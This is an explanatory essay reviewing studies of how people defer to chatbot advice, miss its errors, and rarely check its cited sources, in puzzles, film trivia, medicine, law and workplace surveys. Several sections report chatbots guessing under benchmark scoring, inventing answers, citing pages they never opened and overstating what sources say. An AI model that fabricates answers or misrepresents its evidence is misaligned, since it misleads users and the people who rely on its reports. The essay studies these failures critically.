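In the first experiment, participants with a chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

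The often-quoted 80% overstates the chatbot's effect. The chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people tend to reach by themselves, and people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as those without one, about 54 of every 100 would have been wrong anyway. The chatbot would then be responsible for only about 26 of the 80 wrong answers, which is still a large effect.

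Having a chatbot also made people more confident, with an average rating of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without one. Getting more wrong answers from it did not significantly lower that confidence. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to, though a second experiment didn't find the link with intelligence.

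In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure by giving some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. When the chatbot was wrong, people with the time limit followed its answer 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. Time pressure seems to have hurt people's own reasoning without making them defer more to the chatbot.

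About half of the 450 people in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

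Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they did without it. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Few jobs offer similar feedback. A caseworker, for example, may never find out that a client missed a deduction.

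### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues attribute chatbots' guessing to the benchmarks used to test them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that advice from a chatbot makes people guess as well. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could leave any question blank or say that they didn't know. Little has been written about such details, so the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made up an answer.

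In one experiment with 310 people, those without a chatbot declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for the model's answer declined 3%. In an earlier version with a live chatbot, which sometimes failed to respond, the rates were 36% without the chatbot and 6% with it.

Another experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Some of its 812 participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

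| | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot, no payment | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| Chatbot, no payment | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No chatbot, payment | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| Chatbot, payment | 2% | 17% | 74 |

With these payments, as under Artificial Analysis' scoring, answering only makes sense if you think you're more likely to be right than wrong. People with the chatbot got 17% right and about 81% wrong, so they lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions. People without it lost about 8 cents on average, so both groups would have done better by leaving every question blank.

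Answering more questions can still be rational, because the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right three times out of four should use its answer and feel about 75% confident, close to what these people reported. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when the advice is usually correct. Several better-known models got most of the film questions right, though all failed on the hardest one.

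The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. Across the experiments, people who weren't paid got 27.5% right without the chatbot and 9.2% with it. Many must have swapped a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one, because if they had used it only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have kept the answers they already knew. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually do the opposite with human advisers, moving only about a third of the way towards someone else's opinion even when meeting halfway would be more accurate. That comparison fits the Monash result, although it is between different tasks.

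Payment helped less here than in Shaw and Nave's experiment. In a later version, the researchers reminded participants of the payments before every question, and the share of questions that people with the chatbot declined rose only from 2% to 8%. One likely reason is that people can check a puzzle by doing the sum again, but motivation doesn't help them work out a fact such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants also got no feedback on their answers, so they missed evidence that might have shown them how bad the chatbot was.

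In the final experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results. People declined 35% of the questions when they didn't see the answer and 1% when they did. A chatbot can affect people who didn't choose to consult it, as the case of the prosecutor who cited *R v J* also suggests.

### People whose task is to find the errors

In all of these experiments people were answering questions, whereas a lawyer or manager who reviews a draft is supposed to be looking for mistakes.

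There is less evidence about what people do when the chatbot is wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions at about the same rate as false statements, which is surprising because nothing on the page marks an omission.

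Radiologists reading mammograms seem to have more trouble when AI software misses a possible cancer than when it wrongly flags one. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a study in which radiologists coped well with false alarms, which gave them something specific to check. When the software wrongly flagged nothing, they tended to search the image less thoroughly, which made these errors riskier.

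An overall accuracy score can hide mistakes people make when an AI assistant helps them check AI output. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares people who judged AI output alone with people who had an AI assistant's help. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, gives the sample as 416 people and 35,613 judgements. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with one of the assistants. But on questions that this assistant got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it, which cancelled out the gains on other questions. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the lower accuracy.

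Reviewers' confidence is also an unreliable sign that the output is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote programs. Some of the programs had defects that caused no visible failure, and participants were often highly confident in programs whose defects they had missed. Many had run checks that were too general to reveal the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

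### Whether the ability to spot errors fades

People who rely on a chatbot for long enough might also lose the knowledge they need to catch its mistakes. The most cited evidence is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, an MIT Media Lab study by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025). It followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, midpoint and end. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated, first alone and then again after discussing them with a chatbot. They then judged new items without it.

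This chatbot gave good advice because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong in testing. People were 21 percentage points more accurate while using it. On the new items afterwards, however, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than in the first session. The whole decline was on fabricated news, and they recognised real news as well as before. Conner-Simons reports in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that about a quarter of the participants felt they were improving while their performance fell.

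The 15.3-point fall was measured at the end of each session, just after people had used the chatbot, although it is widely reported as a loss of skill. A lasting loss should also show at the start of the next session. Accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in week four than in week one, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependence or tiredness as partial explanations for the larger fall. Tiredness would have affected the first session too, but people may have made less effort once the task was no longer new.

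The study also had no comparison group that did the same sessions without a chatbot, and 38 of the 105 people recruited dropped out or failed attention checks. It is good evidence that people didn't learn to detect false news from talking to the chatbot, but only weak evidence that they got worse at it.

A more worrying example comes from medicine, though it doesn't involve chatbots. Software can help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study of experienced doctors whose clinics adopted such software. In examinations done without it, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time before the adoption and 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further study.

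Nobody seems to have tracked lawyers, researchers or consultants in this way. It's plausible that a junior solicitor who never reads the insolvency rules will be less likely to notice a fake one, but that would be a failure to learn a skill in the first place, which none of these studies measures.

### Rarer errors may be easier to miss

The planted errors in these experiments are far more common than most workers would ever encounter.

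| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Could participants look things up? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers | 0–47%, depending on the group | The researchers asked them not to |
| Qazi and colleagues, doctors | 3 of 6 cases in the flawed group | Yes, within 75 minutes |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | About half | The researchers told online participants not to use other aids |
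| Marcoccia and colleagues, film details | Nearly all | Not recorded |

If errors are rare, people may stop looking for them. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who search images. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped test mammograms into a hospital's normal work over nine months, at one or two a week. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these mammograms. When radiologists read the same cases in one session, where cancers were much more common, they missed 12%.

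The effect appears to get stronger as targets get rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage, and found that players were very bad at spotting the rarest ones. Adding more people may not help, because a majority vote will miss any target that most of the voters miss. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people labelling medical data, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the cases contained one.

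Research on people who monitor automated systems gives similar results. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, operators are more likely to become complacent when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment, they detected more of a system's failures when it failed more often. But even with an unreliable system, they detected fewer problems than people who did the whole task by hand.

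It's reasonable to expect the same with chatbots, though none of the experiments above tests it directly. Searching an image for a shape is different from judging whether a sentence is true, and a reader may recognise a false claim about a familiar subject without looking for one. The study of caseworkers is a partial test, since their chatbots ranged from 53% to 100% accurate. The caseworkers didn't agree noticeably more often with the more accurate chatbots. However, they could hardly tell how accurate their chatbot was, so they had little chance to become complacent about a reliable one, unlike someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year without a problem.

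Users can miss a larger share of a chatbot's errors and still let fewer through if the chatbot makes fewer errors. Suppose one chatbot gets 50 answers in 100 wrong and its user catches 40% of the errors, so 30 survive. A better chatbot gets 2 in 100 wrong, so even if its user has grown careless and catches only 10%, fewer than 2 survive. These experiments therefore probably exaggerate how many errors get through at work, but they may well underestimate the chance that any particular error does.

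### From the laboratory to the office

Planted errors also differ from real ones in how convincing they are. Gosciak and colleagues chose the most plausible wrong suggestions, and Shaw and Nave used wrong answers that people already find tempting. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones (78.2% compared with 67.2%). The researchers attributed this to having selected questions that most people get wrong, so the result doesn't show that people generally prefer false answers.

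Errors in real work could also be harder to spot than those in experiments. Questions in these experiments usually have short answers, while a report may contain hundreds of claims. An error in a footnote gets much less attention than the only suggestion on a screen. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o or models of similar age. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but nobody has shown that those mistakes are as easy to recognise.

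People at work can often look things up, and they usually have longer than 37 seconds to do it. That could make a big difference if they check. The doctors in Pakistan had their normal reference sources and still scored lower, though they couldn't check everything in the 12 or 13 minutes they had per patient.

Workers also have more at stake than 10 or 20 cents. Payment made people more accurate in both sets of experiments, so a threat to someone's career might have a larger effect. Lawyers kept filing invented cases after courts had begun to fine and suspend people for it, so the threat isn't always enough. But those are the lawyers who got caught, and we don't know how many others checked their citations because they had read about the fines.

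Unlike the two senior lawyers at Pinsent Masons, the participants in most of these experiments also knew that the advice came from AI, or could easily have guessed. The Monash experiment suggests that people might be more willing to correct an error if they think a person made it, but the teachers in that experiment were looking at an obviously unfair grade. A senior lawyer reading a well-written letter from a trusted junior may not notice an error.

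## Answers with cited sources

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, people saw an answer with no source attached. Many chatbots now search before they answer and put links beside their sentences. A link helps people check a sentence only if the page supports it and somebody opens the page, and often at least one of these conditions isn't met.

### From the question to the link

Chatbots that can search the web don't always do so, and the reader may never notice. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Without a search, the answer comes from the model's memory, and the only outward sign is the lack of links. Even a search engine can give answers without links. *Does the Citation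 Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), found that 327 of 3,481 answers to medical questions cited no source.

When a chatbot searches, it rewrites the question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded ChatGPT's searches for 80 questions, running each one 20 times on two versions of the program. In the queries they could observe, neither version searched for the user's exact words. For questions in Chinese, about two-thirds of the runs used only English queries. The rewritten queries are usually shorter, too. In conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. A short query can leave out the country or year the user cared about, and the user then gets a well-sourced answer to a slightly different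 question.

ChatGPT's search returns an average of 19 to 74 pages, depending on the version, and the answer cites six to eight of them. More than 40% of the pages returned appeared in only one of the 20 runs, so two colleagues who ask the same question may get answers based on different pages. Chatbots also use different search engines. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's.

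If the search misses the best document, the reader can't tell from the answer. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested models in a similar situation, using multiple-choice questions on American case law. Each question showed a passage from a court's opinion and asked which holding (a court's decision on a point of law) the passage cited. Demir removed the right holding from 1,670 questions and offered "none of these" as an option. Six models of the kind used in chatbots still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. All six were cheap models with little or no reasoning, so better ones may do better, but the result fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing.

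A chatbot can also cite a page without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. On one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the other pages, Luna worked from extracts in the search results, typically 585 characters long (roughly 90 words). An extract may contain a study's main finding but not the limits stated further down. The reader sees a link to the whole article and will probably assume that the chatbot used all of it.

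Errors can also enter when the chatbot writes the answer. Singha Roy and colleagues call it "smoothing" when a conclusion is stronger or broader than the cited evidence allows. One report stated that one family of image-recognition models needs far fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training data. According to the sources, these models often have as many parameters as others, or more, and can overfit more when data are scarce. The reader sees a confidently worded sentence on the right subject, and some of the cited evidence supports part of it.

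When the researchers gave the models the full text of the cited pages and told them to match each claim to the evidence, the share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the full text nor the instructions alone lowered the share nearly as much.

Finally, the chatbot has to put each link next to the claim it supports. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had AI graders compare each claim with the pages. The citation right after the claim supported only 30% to 46% of claims. Other links in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search found but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page from the search. Invented links were rare, at 1% to 2%.

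A sentence in a chatbot's answer can be true even though the link beside it goes to the wrong page. A reader who opens the link and finds no support for the sentence may reject a correct answer.

In other cases the source is real but doesn't support the claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer might say that the courts are split and cite a case as setting conditions for the defence, when the case says no such thing. According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 court matters in Charlotin's database by 19 October 2026 involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for.

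### How often the page supports the sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in research reports that 14 models wrote from web sources. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts cited to it. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reader who checks only that a link leads to a relevant page can therefore miss unsupported claims.

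Onweller and colleagues found that more searching made the problem worse. They limited two models to different numbers of tool calls (searches and similar actions) and checked the citations again.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, more than nine in ten links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, since a model combining hundreds of passages can easily attribute a fact to the wrong one.

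Part of the fall could come from the scoring. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the researchers' software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the model may have taken from somewhere else. An AI judge, which the researchers had calibrated on 50 to 100 examples, then did the grading. The judge of relevance was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge of facts had the same limit, it would have failed true claims whose evidence came later. These problems probably don't explain all of GPT-5.4's steep decline, but I wouldn't treat 17% as a precise figure.

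Another audit, *DeepTRACE* (2025), found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across AI search engines and research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. Results depend a lot on whether graders score links or claims. A ten-sentence answer with one good link scores 100% if they score links, but might score 10% if they score claims. Amani and colleagues' 30% to 46% is low partly because they counted every claim, including those with no link.

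Newer models still overstate their sources. In Singha Roy and colleagues' tests, about a quarter of the claims from Luna and Sol, a larger model in the same family, were materially overstated, compared with roughly half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These scores also came from an AI judge. A person who rescored a sample agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

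### Legal research tools

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search their own databases of cases, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. The researchers reviewed the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did.

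Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. It answered 42% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

Magesh and colleagues explain why searching is especially hard in law. Most retrieval systems look for text that resembles the question, but a closely matching passage may come from the wrong state or from a case that a later court has overruled. The tools also accepted false assumptions in questions. When one question wrongly assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI didn't correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

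People still apply the 17% to 33% hallucination rate to today's products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution, because the study behind that figure appears to have tested older versions. There doesn't seem to be a comparable public test of current versions.

The closest recent evidence comes from systems that researchers built themselves. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of search method and model on European data protection law and a French-language civil code. The best combination, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% of its answers on the civil code, while the worst did so in nearly half.

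The 20% is largely due to the length of the answers. Only 1.5% of the best system's claims on data protection were unsupported, but each answer contained about 18 claims. If errors fell at random, about 24% of answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985¹⁸). The 8% rate for the civil code may be too low. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate of 17% for the civil code, which should count only claims that contradict the evidence. A stricter rate can't be higher than a looser one if both use the same comparison, so the two rates must differ in some other way.

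Lawyers still file text from these tools. According to Demir, a federal court in New York in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### Forty-six doctors and a retrieval assistant

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when experts do look at the sources. They built an assistant called CORA, which answers multiple-choice questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages it used. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, for a total of 736 decisions.

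The doctor first answered each question alone. The screen then showed CORA's answer and up to five cited documents, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and the doctor rated whether each document supported the answer. After that, the doctor could keep or change the original answer.

When the doctors reconsidered their answers with CORA, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Only one doctor did worse with CORA than alone. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. The researchers also excluded more than half of the original questions because CORA classified its own search results for them as insufficient.

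Doctors judged that 60.6% of the citations supported CORA's answer. Most questions had several citations, and on 80.2% of questions most raters found at least one that supported the answer. CORA was right more often on questions with a supportive citation (92.9%) than on those without one (65.8%).

Chanda and colleagues used two further measures to see whether doctors changed their minds at the right times, which an average can't show. Relative AI reliance is how often the doctor switched to CORA's answer when the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the doctor kept the right answer when CORA was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both. Someone who always adopted CORA's answer would score 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance.

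The doctors scored 64.3% and 64.6%, which looks balanced. But the scores changed dramatically with what the doctors thought of the citations.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

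Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, and in 2 of 25 cases when no citation did.

Both samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true size of the difference is uncertain.

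The bigger difficulty is that nobody randomly assigned perceived support. Doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already half-believed the answer may, for that reason, have both judged the citations generously and switched. The more convincing wrong answers may also have come with more relevant passages. Chanda and colleagues mention earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in answers. That suggests citations can cause some of the effect, though the research measured the trust people reported, not their decisions.

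Chanda and colleagues also argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. That claim is too strong, because a guideline can be out of date and an exam's answer key can be wrong. Still, many of the passages cited for these answers were probably about the right disease but didn't settle the question.

The doctors had good reason to switch to CORA's answer when it had a supportive citation. Among the disagreements in which either the doctor or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 cases with a supportive citation and the doctor in 23. Without one, CORA was still right in 50 and the doctor in 25, yet the doctors mostly kept their own answers. They missed 33 possible corrections that way and avoided 23 errors. As a group, the doctors were no more accurate than CORA alone, so reading the citations hadn't let them keep its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

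### Who opens the links

The doctors in Chanda's study had the passages in front of them and had to rate every one, whereas ordinary users have to click through to a source and rarely do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). Participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

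The 1% figure is slightly low because the researchers counted clicks only on the first three sources in each Overview. Many searches also don't need checking, and few of these people were searching for work that does, such as drafting a court filing.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without telling them to use the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to establish a general rate, but the low click rate is telling because judging accuracy gave the students a good reason to check the references.

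In surveys, people report clicking much more often. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covered six countries, a third of those who saw AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. In the institute's 2026 survey, 42% of chatbot users said they always or often click through to original news sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Of those who click, 44% do so to verify facts, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. In a British survey, just a quarter of the people who use ChatGPT said they click on links, as Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

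These surveys count people and Pew counted visits, so the figures can't match exactly. Someone who opens a link now and then may remember doing it often. But the gap between 1% and a third is large enough to suggest that people overestimate how often they check.

Researchers have more at stake when they cite a source, and most say they read it. In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 13 of 75 admitted that they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The AI tool may not have opened those papers either.

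Checking every link also takes a lot of work. The AI Overviews in *Does the Citation Matter?* averaged 283 words, and those with citations had an average of 8.5 sources. Reading all of those sources would take far longer than reading the answer and would use up most of the time the user had saved.

### What a citation lets a reader do

With a citation, a reader who doubts a figure can open one page and look for it instead of first having to find a suitable source. This works best when the claim is a specific fact, such as a date or a quotation, and the link goes to the exact passage. If the figure isn't there, the citation doesn't support it, though the figure may still be correct.

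A link alone doesn't show that the chatbot opened the page or that the page contains the claim. The link may also lead to the wrong document. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation. After the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's fake opinions to the ruling, both databases at first reproduced the opinion's text with links to the cases it cited, and those links led to other fake cases.

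An answer can be wrong even when the page it cites fully supports it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a legal claim depends on what the authority says and also on things such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. A lawyer who looked up *Casey* would have found the standard there, and would have recognized the error only by knowing that *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overruled *Casey* in 2022.

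## How professionals check chatbot output

A lawyer who wants to catch an overruled case has to check sources beyond the one the chatbot links to. Estimates of how many people check chatbot output at all range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, and much of that spread comes from the research method. Researchers ask people what they do, read logs of their conversations with chatbots, or watch them work with a chatbot's answer on the screen and a search engine available. People's descriptions of their own checking suggest that they decide whether to check each answer, but recordings of what they do suggest that checking is more of a habit that some people have and others don't.

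### What people tell pollsters

One widely quoted figure comes from a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises it as 66% of employees relying on LLM output without verifying its accuracy. KPMG (2025) words the finding more precisely, reporting that 58% of employees in Britain said they "have relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", which includes anyone who did so once.

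The 66% doesn't show that two-thirds of workers usually skip the check. Suppose a careful worker has a 95% chance of checking each chatbot answer and uses 100 answers a year. The chance of checking all 100 is only 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). Nearly every careful but frequent user should therefore admit to having relied on an unchecked answer, so it's more surprising that a third of workers didn't.

Survey questions about people's usual practice are more useful, but the answers vary a lot. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) describes a poll by Resume Now, which offers an AI résumé builder. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) covers one by Omni Calculator, which runs a calculator website. The consultancy Deloitte gives a figure for executives. Ryser and colleagues ran their own survey and also cite one by the accounting firm EY.

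| Source | Who answered | What they said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ryser and colleagues, citing EY | AI users in Germany | 27% regularly verify AI content |
| Deloitte | Executives | Half regularly verify output when making decisions |
| CPA Practice Advisor on Resume Now | Over 1,000 employed Americans | 35% review output rarely or only occasionally |
| Ryser and colleagues, own survey | 187 LLM users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | 38% always verify, 51% sometimes, 11% never |
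| Allwork.Space on Omni Calculator | Over 400 engineers and students | Nearly nine in ten verify before relying on output |

Reviewing a chatbot's output is different from verifying it. Someone who reads a chatbot's email before sending it has reviewed it, even if they haven't compared any of its statements with a source. Verification may be easier for engineers than for policy analysts, because engineers can redo a calculation by hand, but no calculation can show whether a quotation is real.

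A survey's headline result can depend on the question asked. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports another Resume Now survey, published in August 2026, under the headline that 97% of workers put human judgment first. This finding and the April result can both be true, although they seem opposed. A worker may consult a colleague before asking a chatbot about a difficult decision, and still paste in a paragraph from the chatbot without reading it closely.

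Many of these sponsors sell products related to their surveys' findings. A survey by UnlikelyAI, reported by Onrec, found that mistrust of AI is slowing British workers down. UnlikelyAI sells software that it describes as fully accurate, so it benefits if employers believe that checking ordinary chatbots' output wastes time, though the survey may still be right.

The headline of Cawley's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them. The surveys in the table all found much more checking than that, with even the lowest figure above a quarter. Before repeating the claim, a reader would want to know who paid for the survey behind it and whether "verifying" meant checking always, usually or at least once.

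Executives and managers seem to trust AI more than the workers below them do. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, describes an August survey of 5,002 American office workers who use AI, by Charter, a workplace research and media company. In the survey, 32.8% of executives said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of workers below them. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, suggests that AI is good at the summaries executives want but less good at the specific problems junior staff face, which would mean that executives mostly see chatbots' better work.

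Peck points out that Charter measured trust, not whether executives follow a chatbot's advice. Still, a manager's approval does not necessarily mean that a skeptical person has read the output.

### The rules people say they follow

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information), who gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with AI. The workers reported whether they had thought critically about each task. The researchers defined critical thinking broadly, including setting clear goals and refining a prompt as well as checking the output against outside sources.

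Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Workers said they thought critically mainly to improve the quality of their work, avoid bad outcomes and develop their skills. Those who didn't think critically mentioned time pressure or felt it wasn't part of their job. Some hadn't realised they needed to, and others didn't know how to improve an answer in an unfamiliar field.

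These correlations are based on self-reports, and the link with confidence could go in either direction. A worker who has checked fifty of a chatbot's meeting summaries and found no errors has good reason to be more confident and check less. Lee and colleagues also point out that people may have judged an answer carefully before deciding to use it unedited.

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, a quarter of respondents said they decide whether to check an answer by considering what would happen if it were wrong. One respondent reported being more likely to check when an error would do more harm, when their own knowledge isn't enough to judge the answer, and when the answer seems illogical.

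The second part of that rule, which means checking more when you know less, seems to conflict with what Lee and colleagues found. Both could be right, because people who don't know a subject have more reason to check but find checking harder. An insolvency lawyer knows where to find rule 12.37 and roughly what it should contain, while a newcomer may not know that an official text is easily available online.

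Checking only what looks wrong is a weaker rule. Another respondent verifies answers only if they seem wrong or unclear, and several rely on intuition. Of the respondents who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by their poor content. This approach can catch errors that look wrong, but the Pinsent Masons paragraph looked exactly like an insolvency rule. People can also overestimate how well they spot errors, because they remember the ones they caught and never learn about the rest.

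Experience may help people spot chatbot errors. According to Workplace Journal's *Most Brits who use AI do not trust chatbots for work information* (2025), the polling company YouGov found that frequent users were more likely to notice mistakes. A third of daily users said they encountered hallucinations very or fairly often. But daily users also see far more answers, so they would notice more mistakes even if they were no better at recognising them.

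Checking more carefully when the stakes are higher makes more sense, but the stakes can change after the check. At Pinsent Masons, the false rule went from an internal email into a letter to the High Court. Someone who decides not to check a first draft should at least mark it as unchecked, because the next person may assume it's ready to use.

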